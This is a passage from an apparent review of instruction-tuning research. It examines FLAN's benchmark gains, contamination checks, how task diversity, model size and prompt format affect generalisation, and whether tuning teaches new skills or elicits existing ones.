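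StoryCloze is harder to reconcile with the explanation. Its task is to predict the next sentence of a story, which is as close to text completion as HellaSwag, yet it gained 12.7 points. The way the answers were presented may explain part of this gain. Listing the options in the prompt lowered FLAN's scores on the five completion tasks, so for those the researchers left out the list and compared the probabilities of the possible continuations. StoryCloze is not among those five, and its example prompt lists both endings. A model that sees both endings can compare them, while one that scores each separately may favour the more predictable sentence. Scoring StoryCloze both ways would show how much this matters.

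Redundant instructions could explain an unchanged score, but not the 20-point drop on ReCoRD. ReCoRD's answer options are long pieces of news text, and tuning on many short answers may have made the model worse at judging text like this, though the paper does not test this explanation.

The explanation fits the small changes on PIQA, WSC273, HellaSwag and Winogrande, but it does not predict the two large changes in the table. It also cannot account for most of GPT-3's lead on HellaSwag, because the untuned LaMDA-PT was already 21.9 points behind.

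### Overlap with the pretraining text

FLAN's rule covers only the tuning data, so LaMDA-PT's pretraining text could still have included some test questions. Wei and colleagues checked for this with a method from the GPT-3 paper. They marked a test item as "dirty" if a run of about 13 words from it appeared in the pretraining text, then compared the score on the clean items with the score on the whole test.

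For two of the main results, the check is reassuring. On StoryCloze, 99.6% of the items were clean, and FLAN scored 92.1% with or without the dirty ones. On OpenBookQA, 85.0% were clean, and the score was 74.8% on those and 74.6% overall. (The check used a single template, so these scores differ from the averages above.)

ANLI R1 had only 14 clean items out of 1,000, too few for a meaningful comparison. The researchers found that 97.3% of the overlaps were in the background passage, which comes from Wikipedia, not in the statement the model has to judge. Having seen the passage before does not reveal whether a newly written statement follows from it, so they thought the overlap was unlikely to affect the score.

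PIQA and ReCoRD were the other two datasets on which the model's score on clean items was more than 1% below its overall score. In 93 of PIQA's 1,838 items, both the goal and its solution overlapped with the pretraining text. Both datasets are also completion tasks, so having read the exact sentence could give away the answer.

The check is weakest for these tasks. In it, FLAN scored 23.7% on PIQA overall, compared with 80.9% in the main results and 50% for guessing. It scored 4.6% instead of 67.8% on ReCoRD, 28.5% instead of 56.4% on HellaSwag, and 39.4% instead of 67.3% on Winogrande. The paper attributes the differences to using one template and calls them slight, but they are slight only on most of the other datasets. A score well below chance on a two-choice test suggests that many outputs did not count as valid answers. Comparing clean and dirty items under those conditions reveals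 little about the scores in the main table.

The check also left out SST-2 and the other sentiment datasets, because it covered only a set of tests that FLAN shared with GPT-3. Overlap alone is unlikely to have produced the 41.6-point gain on SST-2, since the untuned model was trained on the same text and scored 51.0%. Overlap could still have contributed if tuning helped the model use what it had memorised.

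A search for matching words also cannot detect whether the training data contained the same kind of task in another form. For example, Webson and colleagues point out that websites listing trivia questions with their answers amount to training data for question answering. For FLAN, "unseen" therefore means that the task type was absent from tuning, though it may have appeared in pretraining.

Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, looked for the effects of such exposure in the GPT-3 series and several open models. After controlling for dataset difficulty, they found that the models did better on datasets released before their training data was created than on those released afterward. On classification tasks that could not have been in the training data, the models rarely did significantly better, in the statistical sense, than a program that always gives the most common label,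 whether zero-shot or few-shot. The finding covers models from 2023 and earlier. It is a reason for caution about FLAN's absolute scores, since the test datasets were already public in 2021, but less of a reason for caution about its gains over an untuned model with the same pretraining.

### How much social judgement the tests required

The FLAN collection included no datasets on politeness, empathy or hate, so FLAN did not test those judgements directly. None of its tests required reasoning about a false belief, though a few came closer to testing social understanding than the rest.

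StoryCloze items often involve people's motives. In one, friends tease Caroline because she never drinks fizzy drinks, then challenge her to drink a soda. The story states that she wants to win, and the correct ending has her drink it in one gulp, so the model only has to connect a stated wish with an action. A socially nuanced version would leave the reader to infer why Caroline gives in.

Some CommitmentBank items depend on how people express themselves in conversation. In one, a speaker says of an exercise routine, "I can't say that I really enjoy it", and the model has to decide whether she really enjoys it. The correct answer is no, but taken literally, the remark only declines to claim enjoyment, so the model has to recognise an understatement. FLAN's average on this dataset rose from 42.9% to 64.1%, but there were only 56 items and scores varied widely between templates, so the result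 is weak evidence about understatement in general.

CosmosQA questions are about likely causes and effects in everyday personal stories, which can include people's reasons and reactions. FLAN improved from 34.1% to 58.4%, while a fine-tuned BERT-large reached 67.1%. The score combines questions about people with questions about physical events.

Sentiment analysis concerns feelings, but reviewers usually state theirs openly. FLAN averaged 97.8% on Yelp reviews and 94.1% on IMDB, but 69.9% on Sentiment140, a set of tweets. Tweets are short and often lack context, which may explain part of the difference. The untuned model scored 41.4% on the tweets, so tuning still added 28.5 points.

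## What the gains depend on: tasks, model size and data

FLAN's gains came from a model with 137 billion weights, tuned on dozens of datasets with ten templates each. Wei and colleagues and several later teams varied the model size, the number of datasets and the number of templates one at a time to find out which mattered.

### Clusters, datasets and templates

Wei and colleagues held out three clusters: NLI, commonsense reasoning, and closed-book question answering, in which the model gets no passage to consult. They tuned the model on one of the remaining clusters, then two, up to seven, adding those with the most datasets first. Each addition raised the average score on the held-out clusters, except sentiment analysis, which had almost no effect. The score was still rising at seven clusters.

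The sentiment result is weak evidence about social tasks, because none of the three held-out clusters involves judging feelings or manners. The order in which clusters were added may also matter, since the model can gain from a later cluster only what it has not already learned from earlier ones. Wei and colleagues note that the test cannot be used to rank the clusters by usefulness.

Adding a cluster adds both a new type of task and more datasets. To separate the two effects, the researchers kept all seven clusters and varied the number of datasets in each. Using up to four datasets per cluster instead of one raised the average score by almost 10%. Using ten templates per dataset instead of one barely helped when each cluster had one dataset, and did not help when each had four. This surprised the researchers, who had written ten templates to keep the model from overfitting to one wording.

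Sanh, Webson and colleagues got a different result with T0. Increasing the number of prompts per dataset from one to an average of 5.7 raised the median score on eight of eleven held-out datasets and narrowed the spread between wordings on seven. Adding prompts that reverse or otherwise change the task raised the median further on nine. They suspect that their prompts, from 36 contributors, vary more than FLAN's. One prompt, for example, presents paraphrase detection as a Quora administrator asking whether to merge two posts. Ten close rewordings may teach a model little more than one does. Another possible reason, from Wei and colleagues, is that a model as large as theirs does not easily overfit to a single task. Neither team tuned its model on the other's templates, so both explanations remain open.

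The presence of instructions matters more than their number. Wei and colleagues tuned one model on bare inputs and outputs, and another on inputs preceded only by the name of the task and dataset. Averaged over four held-out clusters, the model without any label scored 37.3 and the model with names 47.0, compared with 55.2 for FLAN. Training on many tasks therefore does not produce the whole effect by itself. (The model with names did beat FLAN on NLI, but largely because of its score on the tiny CommitmentBank test.)

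### From dozens of tasks to 1,800

Sixty-two datasets are too few to show a long trend. In *Super-NaturalInstructions*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) assembled 1,616 tasks of 76 types and used them to tune T5 models, called Tk-Instruct. They tested the models on 119 English tasks whose types were absent from the training data. They scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer on a scale of 0 to 100.

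The score grew log-linearly with the number of training tasks, up to all 757 English ones. Each doubling raised it by about the same amount, so going from 350 tasks to 700 helped roughly as much as going from 50 to 100. Extra examples of the same task helped much less, and the score stopped improving at 64 examples per task.

The largest Tk-Instruct model, with 11 billion weights, scored 62.0, compared with 30.2 for untuned T5. InstructGPT, with 175 billion weights, scored 52.1. T5 fine-tuned on up to 1,000 labelled examples of each test task scored 74.3, which serves as an upper limit. Instruction tuning thus closed about 72% of the gap between untuned T5 and that limit.

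The Flan 2022 collection raised the count to 1,836 tasks. Hyung Won Chung and colleagues at Google first used it in *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* (2022) to produce Flan-T5 and Flan-PaLM, which is based on a Google model with up to 540 billion weights. Longpre and colleagues then tuned T5 models of five sizes on random subsets, from eight tasks to the full collection. Accuracy on MMLU, which was not in the training data, again rose log-linearly, and every model except the smallest did best when tuned on all the tasks.

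On tasks that were in the mixture, by contrast, performance peaked when the mixture contained around 200 tasks and then declined, though the larger models peaked later and lost less. Iyer and colleagues saw a milder contrast when they tuned a 30-billion-parameter OPT model on 16 to 1,024 tasks. Scores rose on new task types and on new datasets of familiar types, but stayed flat on tasks the model had trained on.

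Toxic language detection was among the tasks that improved most in the OPT experiment. It is one of the few tasks in these studies that involve social judgement. However, the training mixture contained other toxicity datasets, so the improvement does not show that training on unrelated tasks would help.

The number of tasks is also a crude measure of variety. Longpre and colleagues removed one source at a time from an equally weighted mixture. Removing Super-NaturalInstructions, which supplies most of the 1,836 tasks, lowered MMLU accuracy by only 0.5 points, from 47.3% to 46.8%. Removing the much smaller set of tasks from T0's collection lowered it by 2.6 points. Longpre and colleagues caution that going beyond 1,800 tasks may help little unless developers also consider diversity and quality.

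### Does tuning harm small models?

Wei and colleagues repeated their cluster experiment with models of 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion weights. On held-out tasks, instruction tuning improved the two largest models and made the other three worse. They suggested that learning about 40 tasks uses up a small model's capacity, while a large model has room left to learn to follow instructions in general.

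T0 improved with only 3 billion weights, however, and the two studies differ in several ways:

| | FLAN size test | T0 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of tuning | Harm at 8 billion weights and below, gains at 68 and 137 billion | Gains at 3 and 11 billion |
| Base model | Reads text left to right, pretrained to predict the next token | T5, which reads the whole prompt with one component and writes the answer with another |
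| Pretraining task | Next token only | Filling in missing text, then next token |
| Templates | Ten per dataset | About eight per dataset, more varied |
| Tokens per training step | 8,192 | About 1 million |
| Prompts for the untuned model | GPT-3's, in the main results | The same as for the tuned model |
| Held-out tasks | NLI, closed-book questions, commonsense | NLI, coreference, sentence completion, word senses |

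Sanh and colleagues single out the base model and the variety of the prompts, but a later result makes the prompts a less likely cause. When Longpre and colleagues tuned a 3-billion-weight T5 model on the original FLAN collection, it scored 41.4% on MMLU zero-shot, well above the 25% expected by chance. FLAN's data evidently do not ruin every small model, although this test was easier than a new task cluster because the collection includes other multiple-choice questions. The capacity explanation also looks doubtful. If 40 tasks could fill a model with 8 billion weights, a T5 model with 3 billion should not have kept improving on MMLU as the number of tasks rose to 1,836.

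OPT is a better comparison for FLAN's base model because it also reads left to right. Iyer and colleagues tested OPT on 15 datasets from FLAN's tests, some of which were of task types included in the tuning mixture, and found that instruction tuning raised the zero-shot average from 39.2% to 60.9% with 30 billion weights and from 40.6% to 65.7% with 175 billion. They take this as evidence against FLAN's size threshold. But Wei and colleagues tested no model between 8 and 68 billion weights, so a threshold of 20 billion would fit both studies. The OPT model with 1.3 billion weights is more informative, and its results are mixed. Tuning raised its zero-shot MMLU accuracy from 23.5% to 34.9% but lowered its score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, from 27.9% to 26.5%.

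The choice of prompt for the untuned model may account for part of the disagreement. Iyer and colleagues tested the 30-billion-weight OPT on StoryCloze, the story-ending task, in two ways:

| StoryCloze, zero-shot accuracy, % | Untuned | Tuned | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One prompt adapted from GPT-3 | 80.3 | 80.1 | −0.2 |
| Average over a varied set of prompts | 55.5 | 90.7 | +35.2 |

Tuning brought no gain with the prompt that GPT-3's developers had refined for an untuned model, but a very large gain with prompts that people had written as ordinary instructions. T0's untuned baseline was given ordinary instructions. If the small FLAN models were compared with baselines that used GPT-3's prompts, as in the main experiment, those baselines scored higher than they would have with ordinary instructions. This is only a partial explanation, since it does not account for why tuning failed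 only in the small models. The difference between prompts does show that "tuning helps" can mean either that the best achievable score rises or that users no longer need to find the right wording. Both happened on StoryCloze, where the tuned model's average over varied prompts was about 10 points above the untuned model's score with the refined prompt.

Gains also depend on how well the base model already performs. Iyer and colleagues collected scores from 2022 for models before and after tuning on about 1,800 to 2,000 tasks. The models had five solved examples in the prompt for MMLU and three for BIG-Bench Hard:

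| Base model | Weights, billions | MMLU, % | BIG-Bench Hard, % |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OPT | 1.3 | 25.9 → 29.5 | 27.9 → 26.5 |
| T5 | 11 | 25.9 → 54.9 | 29.5 → 45.3 |
| OPT | 30 | 26.1 → 43.2 | 28.4 → 30.9 |
| PaLM | 62 | 55.1 → 59.6 | 37.4 → 47.5 |
| OPT | 175 | 34.2 → 47.1 | 30.2 → 35.7 |
| PaLM | 540 | 71.3 → 73.5 | 49.1 → 57.9 |

Instruction tuning raised T5's MMLU score by 29 points, from near chance, but raised the largest PaLM model's by only 2.2. Flan-T5, the tuned T5, also outscored a tuned OPT model 16 times its size. Iyer and colleagues point out that T5 was pretrained on about 1 trillion tokens and OPT on 180 billion, and that their architectures and tuning methods also differ. Size alone therefore predicts neither the gain nor the final score well. By 2025, Olmo 3 Think, with 7 billion weights, reached 74.9 on MMLU after supervised tuning, slightly above Flan-PaLM's 73.5, though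 the test conditions differed.

Within one family of models, size helps. Wang and colleagues found that T5's scores on unseen tasks rose log-linearly with its number of parameters. Tuning on a wider variety of tasks can make up for some of the difference in size. T5-large scored 48.0 after tuning on 757 tasks, while the 3-billion-parameter version scored 48.4 after tuning on 128.

### Solved examples in the training prompts

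A developer who wants a model to work zero-shot might be expected to train it only on zero-shot prompts. Wang and colleagues tested how closely training and test prompts need to match. They trained 3-billion-weight models on task definitions, on pairs of solved examples, or on both together, and scored each with ROUGE-L:

| Training prompts | Tested with definition | Tested with two examples | Tested with both |
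|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Definition | 45.0 | 36.4 | 46.4 |
| Two examples | 22.4 | 49.3 | 52.3 |
| Both | 42.1 | 49.0 | 54.3 |

A model trained only on examples did badly when it received only a definition. Training on both lowered the score by about three points in that case but made the model far more flexible. A change in instruction style can hurt performance just as much. T0 scored 32.3 on these tasks, barely above untuned T5's 30.2, and Wang and colleagues suspect that T0's training prompts were too different from their own, whose definitions average 57 words.

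Longpre and colleagues mixed zero-shot prompts, few-shot prompts and "chain-of-thought" examples, in which the answer includes worked reasoning. They then removed one ingredient at a time from the data for a 3-billion-weight Flan-T5 model. Each cell gives the zero-shot score followed by the few-shot score:

| Training data | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard | Reasoning tasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full mixture | 50.3 / 52.4 | 26.2 / 39.3 | 35.8 / 34.1 |
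| No worked reasoning | 47.5 / 46.9 | 18.2 / 30.0 | 28.8 / 24.6 |
| No few-shot prompts | 47.3 / 38.7 | 27.6 / 30.8 | 38.9 / 28.6 |
| No reversed tasks | 41.7 / 41.2 | 18.4 / 24.2 | 32.2 / 23.5 |
| No balancing of sources | 45.4 / 45.8 | 15.1 / 24.3 | 32.3 / 30.5 |

Removing reversed tasks lowered zero-shot MMLU accuracy by 8.6 points, more than removing any other ingredient. It made almost no difference on tasks in the training mixture, so reversal seems to help mainly with unfamiliar tasks. Few-shot prompts added 13.7 points to few-shot MMLU accuracy, more than any other ingredient, and three points to zero-shot accuracy. In a separate experiment, a 5% share of few-shot prompts was enough to improve zero-shot performance markedly. Longpre and colleagues conclude that mixing prompts helps in every setting, but in their table, zero-shot scores were higher without few-shot prompts by 1.4 points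 on BIG-Bench Hard and 3.1 points on the reasoning tasks.

Iyer and colleagues had less success with solved examples and left them out of their final models. In their trials, the average five-shot score fell from 56.0 to between 51.6 and 55.0. Most of the drop came from word analogies and from stereotype detection, which fell from 79.9 to between 65.9 and 69.1 because the models stopped following the required output format. Five-shot accuracy on MMLU, which they scored from answer probabilities, stayed level or rose by up to 2.7 points.

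The model may have overfitted to the separators between examples, since changing them at test time greatly reduced the problem. The Flan collection varies its separators during training, which may be why Longpre and colleagues did not see this problem. The choice of tests also matters, as Iyer and colleagues did see gains of 2 to 3% on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, the two held-out tests in the Flan study.

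### Small amounts of reasoning and dialogue

When worked reasoning made up just 1% of its training data, OPT scored higher on held-out reasoning tasks and also on cause and effect, stereotype detection and toxicity detection. Larger shares brought smaller gains on several of these tasks.

Conversation data had the opposite effect. When Iyer and colleagues added dialogues amounting to 0.5% of the mixture, zero-shot stereotype detection fell from 58.9 to 51.9, and five-shot toxicity detection from 70.0 to 65.4. They read the outputs and found that the model had become worse at producing the exact words or format the task required. They warn against reading the lower stereotype score as a sign of a more biased model. The same caution applies to politeness and empathy scores when the model has to generate the label.

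### Variety in more recent work

Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly support the early finding that variety matters more than quantity, but they test it in other kinds of training. *DIVE* (2026) trained models to use software tools. With the total fixed at 12,000 examples, drawing tools from four domains instead of one improved performance on unfamiliar tasks and tools. Expanding a single kind of research task from 12,000 examples to 48,000 did not make up for the missing variety, and on most tests the added examples widened the gap.

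*Forge* (2026), which applied reinforcement learning to hard optimisation problems, offers weaker evidence. Training on ten tasks gave an average of 53.6 on unfamiliar tests, compared with 53.0 for three tasks with 3.3 times as much data each. The 0.6-point lead is small, though the paper calls it striking. It suggests that spreading the data over more tasks did not hurt performance.

Neither study separates the number of tasks from their variety. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) did so with 480 models on artificial tasks that the models had to infer from examples in the prompt. It independently varied the number of training tasks, from 4 to 2,048, and their similarity. Models trained on too few tasks failed even on new tasks similar to those in training. Models trained on many similar tasks handled new tasks of that kind but failed on less similar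 ones. They handled both only when the training tasks were numerous and varied. If instruction tuning works similarly, adding hundreds of question-answering datasets would do little to improve a model's judgement of politeness.

Generated data make it easy to have many templates. *FineInstructions* (2026) used 4.3 million templates, compared with FLAN's 620, to produce about 1.08 billion instructions from pretraining documents. Even so, variety grew slowly. The number of distinct templates in use followed

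y ≈ 16,891 × x^0.24

where x is the number of documents, so doubling the variety takes about 18 times as many documents. Older collections also remain in use as ingredients. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) trained on Tülu-v2, a mixture that combines Flan data with chatbot conversations and model-written replies.

Other early findings are harder to apply today. The limit of 64 examples per task came from short labelled tasks with fixed definitions, and it has no obvious equivalent in a set of two million requests that nearly all differ. FLAN's finding about small models has not proved true as a general rule. Developers now routinely tune models with fewer than 8 billion weights, including the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3.

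## New ability or better use of an old one

Instruction tuning can improve a model's performance on an unseen task in two ways. The learning hypothesis is that tuning teaches skills the model lacked after pretraining, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The elicitation hypothesis is that the model already had these skills, and tuning teaches it to treat a prompt as a request and to answer in the right form.

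*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) defines elicitation as raising the likelihood of behaviour the base model could already produce, and creation as adding behaviour it could not. The paper warns against assuming that supervised tuning only elicits, since good enough demonstrations may teach the model behaviour it would never have produced by itself.

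The hypotheses lead to different predictions:

| | Learning | Elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of valid answers that are right | Rises | Stays about the same |
| More training data | Keeps helping | Stops helping early |
| Untuned model with a good prompt | Stays behind | Nearly catches up |
| Information inside the model | New information appears | Existing information reaches the answer |

Both can hold for the same model on different tasks, so the evidence has to show how much each contributes.

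### Valid answers and right answers

To separate form from judgement, recall that accuracy equals the valid-answer rate times accuracy among valid answers.

Suppose an untuned model gives a permitted label for 40% of items, and half of those labels are correct. Its accuracy is 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20. After tuning, it gives a permitted label for 98% of items, and 52% of those labels are correct, so its accuracy is 0.98 × 0.52 = 0.51. If only the share of permitted labels had changed, accuracy would have reached 0.98 × 0.50 = 0.49. About 29 of the 31 percentage points gained therefore come from giving permitted labels more often, and only about two come from more of those labels being correct.

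This calculation assumes that the items the untuned model answered were typical, but they may have been mostly easy ones. On 100 items, it gave 40 valid answers, 20 of them right. Suppose it would have got only 30% right on the 58 further items that it answers after tuning. It would then have scored about 37 (20 + 17.4) if forced to answer them. Form would account for 17 points of the 31-point gain and judgement for 14. If the skipped items were instead easier than the others, tuning could have made the model's judgement worse while its score rose.

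Researchers can avoid this selection problem by making both models answer every item, for example through constrained decoding, which allows only tokens that lead to a permitted label.

*Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (Kung and Peng, 2023) measured how often a T5 model with 770 million weights, tuned on Super-NaturalInstructions, answered with one of the permitted labels. Training on one example from each of about 750 tasks raised this valid-answer rate on unseen classification tasks from 27% to 97%. Accuracy rose from 12.8% to 43%, close to the 42.6% scored by a program that picked permitted labels at random. Dividing accuracy by the valid-answer rate gives about 47% before tuning and 44% after, so these averages show no improvement in judgement.

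With 200 examples per task, accuracy reached 52%. Better formatting cannot explain this further rise, because nearly all the answers were already valid. The model had started to do better than guessing, although this gain was much smaller than the first one.

Constrained decoding also reversed the ranking of two tuned models in this study. In the table, the third column is the second divided by the first:

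| | Valid answers, % | Accuracy, % | Accuracy among valid answers, % | Accuracy with constrained decoding, % |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random guessing | 100 | 42.7 | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| T0 | 64.6 | 34.0 | 52.7 | 51.3 |
| Tk-Instruct, ten examples per task | 96.2 | 44.3 | 46.0 | 47.1 |

T0 appears to do worse than guessing when it can answer freely, but it does better than guessing when it must choose a permitted label. Its accuracy among valid answers is close to its constrained score, so excluding invalid answers introduced little selection bias here. The bias could be larger in tasks about hate or insults, where a model may refuse the most offensive items.

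### Whether the instruction matters

If skills from the training tasks carried over by themselves, a model could acquire them without seeing an instruction. Wei and colleagues trained versions of FLAN on bare inputs or dataset names, which tests this idea. The table gives the results for each held-out cluster. For comparison, the first row averages the paper's scores for the untuned model on the same datasets.

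| Training prompts | Test prompts | NLI | Reading | Closed-book questions | Translation | Average |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No tuning | GPT-3's prompts | 47.0 | 60.9 | 35.9 | 10.0 | 38.5 |
| Inputs only | Instructions | 50.5 | 58.2 | 25.5 | 15.0 | 37.3 |
| Dataset names | Instructions | 52.8 | 63.0 | 44.8 | 25.9 | 46.6 |
| Dataset names | Dataset names | 60.2 | 64.9 | 40.8 | 21.9 | 47.0 |
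| Instructions | Instructions | 56.2 | 77.4 | 56.6 | 30.7 | 55.2 |

Fine-tuning a model on the tasks without instructions left its average score roughly where it was before tuning. Adding dataset names closed about half of the gap between that model and FLAN, presumably because a name identifies the task. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the gains come from skills learned on the training tasks. However, the model trained on inputs alone was first given instructions in the test, so the unfamiliar prompts may have hidden some of what it had learned.

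FLAN's result shows that training with instructions helps, but not how much of their meaning the model uses. Kung and Peng cut the task definitions in Super-NaturalInstructions down to a list of permitted labels, or removed them altogether for tasks with free-form answers. Models trained and tested with these reduced definitions did almost as well as models given the full ones. LLaMA-7B, a larger model, scored 4.4% on classification before tuning, 56.6% after training with reduced definitions and 59.2% after training with full ones.

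In another experiment, they replaced the solved example in each training prompt with one that had the right format but a wrong answer. This made almost no difference with up to 50 training items per task, and only a slight one with 200.

The models may still have learned something about the tasks. The wrong answers appeared only in the prompt, and the model was still trained to produce correct ones. In the experiment with reduced definitions, the prompts also kept solved examples from which a model could work out the task. The finding may not extend to chat models. Alpaca, a version of LLaMA tuned on 52,000 varied instructions, dropped from 44.4 to 34.8 on free-form tasks when it received reduced definitions, but only from 45.1 to 41.7 on classification.

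Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, also gave models misleading instructions. They wrote more than 30 templates for RTE, an NLI test. Some templates contained the right question, while others contained a question about something else, such as whether the text was sports news, or an irrelevant remark between the two sentences.

Without solved examples, the 3-billion-parameter T0 did about as well with misleading instructions as with proper ones. T0++, a larger version tuned on more datasets, was the only model that did significantly better with proper instructions than with every other kind. But it scored 78% when the prompt asked whether the text was grammatically correct, the same as with one of the proper instructions. If it had judged grammar, it would have answered yes every time and scored 52.7%, because all the sentences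 are grammatical. It still scored 72% when a remark about Middle English inflections replaced the question.

This only partly fits the elicitation hypothesis. T0++ could compare the two sentences, but the prompt's layout seems to have triggered the comparison more than the request did. The experiment also can't show where the skill came from. T0's tuning data included no NLI, but it did include paraphrase detection, which is similar.

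The answer words mattered more than the instruction. ALBERT, a small model that Webson and Pavlick trained on 32 examples, had a median accuracy 22.2 points lower when "yes" and "no" were swapped, so that "no" meant the sentence followed. If models rely on familiar layouts and words in this way, they might answer a question about politeness as if it were about sentiment.

### How little tuning is enough

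The elicitation hypothesis implies that a small amount of tuning should improve performance a lot. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen pairs of prompts and replies, about 750,000 tokens in all. They were testing what they call the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which formats to use with people.

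Crowd workers compared LIMA's replies to 300 new prompts with those of other models. They preferred LIMA's reply or saw no clear difference in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, and preferred GPT-4's reply in the other 57%. Against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, they preferred LIMA's reply or saw no clear difference in 65% of comparisons. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size tuned on 52,000 examples. People judging open-ended replies respond to style as well as content, so this test favors the hypothesis.

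Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, removed the prompts from the LIMA data and trained Llama-2-7B on the replies alone. A judge model then compared its output with that of an ordinary instruction-tuned version, so a win rate of 50% would mean equal quality:

| Change to Llama-2-7B | Win rate against the instruction-tuned version, % |
|---|---:|
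| None | 2.4 |
| Training on replies without instructions | 43.3 |
| Training on school mathematics only | 23.7 |
| Training on poems only | 22.9 |
| Training on chess games only | 2.1 |
| Three hand-written rules, no training | 24.4 |

A model trained only on poems could write an ordinary biography or recipe when asked for one, though the chess model mostly produced more chess moves. The hand-written rules multiply the base model's probability for each next token by a correction:

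new probability ∝ base probability × rule probability

One rule makes the reply gradually more likely to end, another penalises repetition, and a third changes the probabilities of 15 words by fixed amounts.

Hewitt and colleagues found a likely reason why so little was needed. They compared the probabilities a model assigned to the real reply to an instruction and to a good reply to some other instruction. The base model assigned the higher probability to the real reply in 80.4% of cases, compared with 77.4% for the tuned model. The base model could already match replies to instructions, and they suggest that it fails to answer because it assigns an even higher probability to text that is not a reply.

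Hidden instructions in the pretraining data could produce the same results, so the researchers repeated the main experiment with an OLMo model whose developers had not deliberately included any. Training on replies alone gave a similar win rate of 43.7%.

Training without instructions worked here but brought FLAN no average gain, probably because the answers in the two datasets were so different. LIMA's replies all show what a helpful reply looks like, but the right kind of answer in FLAN's data depends on the task, which the instruction specifies.

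A reply can also read well without being correct. Hewitt and colleagues describe the rule-based answers as coherent, but consider only one of the three examples they print really good. Their experiments are strong evidence that a base model needs little help to start answering, but weaker evidence that its judgement is as good as a tuned model's.

### Where more training keeps helping

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, replied to LIMA with tests that have a correct answer. They tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on the LIMA data and another on 1,000 examples of the task itself. They also had GPT-4o choose the better of the two models' replies:

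| | Accuracy, LIMA data | Accuracy, task data | LIMA version preferred | Task version preferred |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| School mathematics | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Questions with several steps | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

On mathematics, the judge overwhelmingly preferred the model that usually gave wrong answers, so preference tests like those in the LIMA study can't show that a model has mastered a task.

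Raghavendra and colleagues also had GPT-4o sort the models' mistakes. Most of the improvement in format came within the first 100 training examples, as the superficial alignment hypothesis would predict, but reasoning errors kept falling with more data. Across mathematics, programming and other tasks, accuracy followed a power law:

accuracy ∝ (number of examples)^(1/b)

where b is a constant fitted to each task and model.

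This counts against the claim that a few examples are enough for any task. But for mathematics and the multi-step questions, the researchers trained and tested the models on the same task, so the result is weaker evidence about whether tuning on some tasks teaches skills for others.

A less well-known experiment in the FLAN paper comes closer to answering that question. Wei and colleagues kept the weights of FLAN and its untuned base model fixed and trained a soft prompt for each, a set of ten adjustable vectors placed before the input. Training these vectors amounts to an automatic search for a good prompt. If the untuned model lacked only the right prompt, it should catch up with FLAN. They tested both models on eight SuperGLUE tasks and, as in the main results, FLAN had not been tuned on any task from the same cluster as the one being tested.

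| Data for training the soft prompt | Untuned, average | FLAN, average | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 32 examples | 63.8 | 78.1 | 14.3 |
| Full training set | 79.2 | 87.4 | 8.2 |

The gap narrowed with more data but did not close. It was widest on WiC, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. With the full training set, the untuned model reached 54.9%, little better than guessing, and FLAN reached 74.0%. Ten vectors may be too few to bring out everything the untuned model can do, so this doesn't prove that FLAN had learned a new skill. But it is some of the better evidence that tuning on other tasks teaches more than the form of an answer.

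Results with chat data were less encouraging. In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) tuned Llama 2 models either by adjusting all the weights or with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. With LoRA, increasing the data from 1,000 examples to 52,000 or 326,000 did not significantly improve GPT-4's ratings. LoRA with 1,000 examples also beat full tuning with 326,000 on factual accuracy and usefulness.

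Full tuning did teach the models something, but often the wrong thing. Experts marked phrases that were false or unhelpful, and about 72% of these phrases occurred in the tuning data. One model gave "Hooptown USA" as the longest word in English, apparently because a training example used that name for the city that hosts the world's largest basketball tournament.

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning does not improve knowledge or skills, but limit this claim to the open datasets of the time and to single-turn conversations. Meta's chat version of Llama 2 7B did better than any model the researchers tuned, which they attribute to human feedback or to larger and better tuning data. Their result therefore doesn't set a limit on what tuning can achieve.

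### How much information post-training adds

Part of this dispute is about what it means for a model to "already have" a skill. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace the phrase with a quantity they can estimate:

C(T at score δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given the model weights θ

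The program may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights, all of which count towards its length. A short program means the model needs little added information to do the task. No procedure can compute the shortest length exactly, so the researchers looked for programs that work and reported their lengths as upper bounds.

They tested mathematics, translation and instruction following at different stages of training. Pretraining first made strong performance reachable, but getting a pretrained model's best scores typically required a program of megabytes to gigabytes. After post-training, programs shorter by several orders of magnitude reached the same scores. For some combinations of model and task, a 151-kilobyte program was enough for strong performance.

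This gives both sides some support. Pretraining makes the performance possible, but if someone must supply gigabytes of extra information to obtain it, it is a stretch to say that the model already had the skill. Post-training evidently makes the skill much easier to use. This effect can't all be attributed to instruction tuning, because the post-training of Olmo 3, one of the models tested, also includes reinforcement learning. Olmo 3's pretraining data also contained instructions, which gave its base model a head start.

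### What changes inside the model

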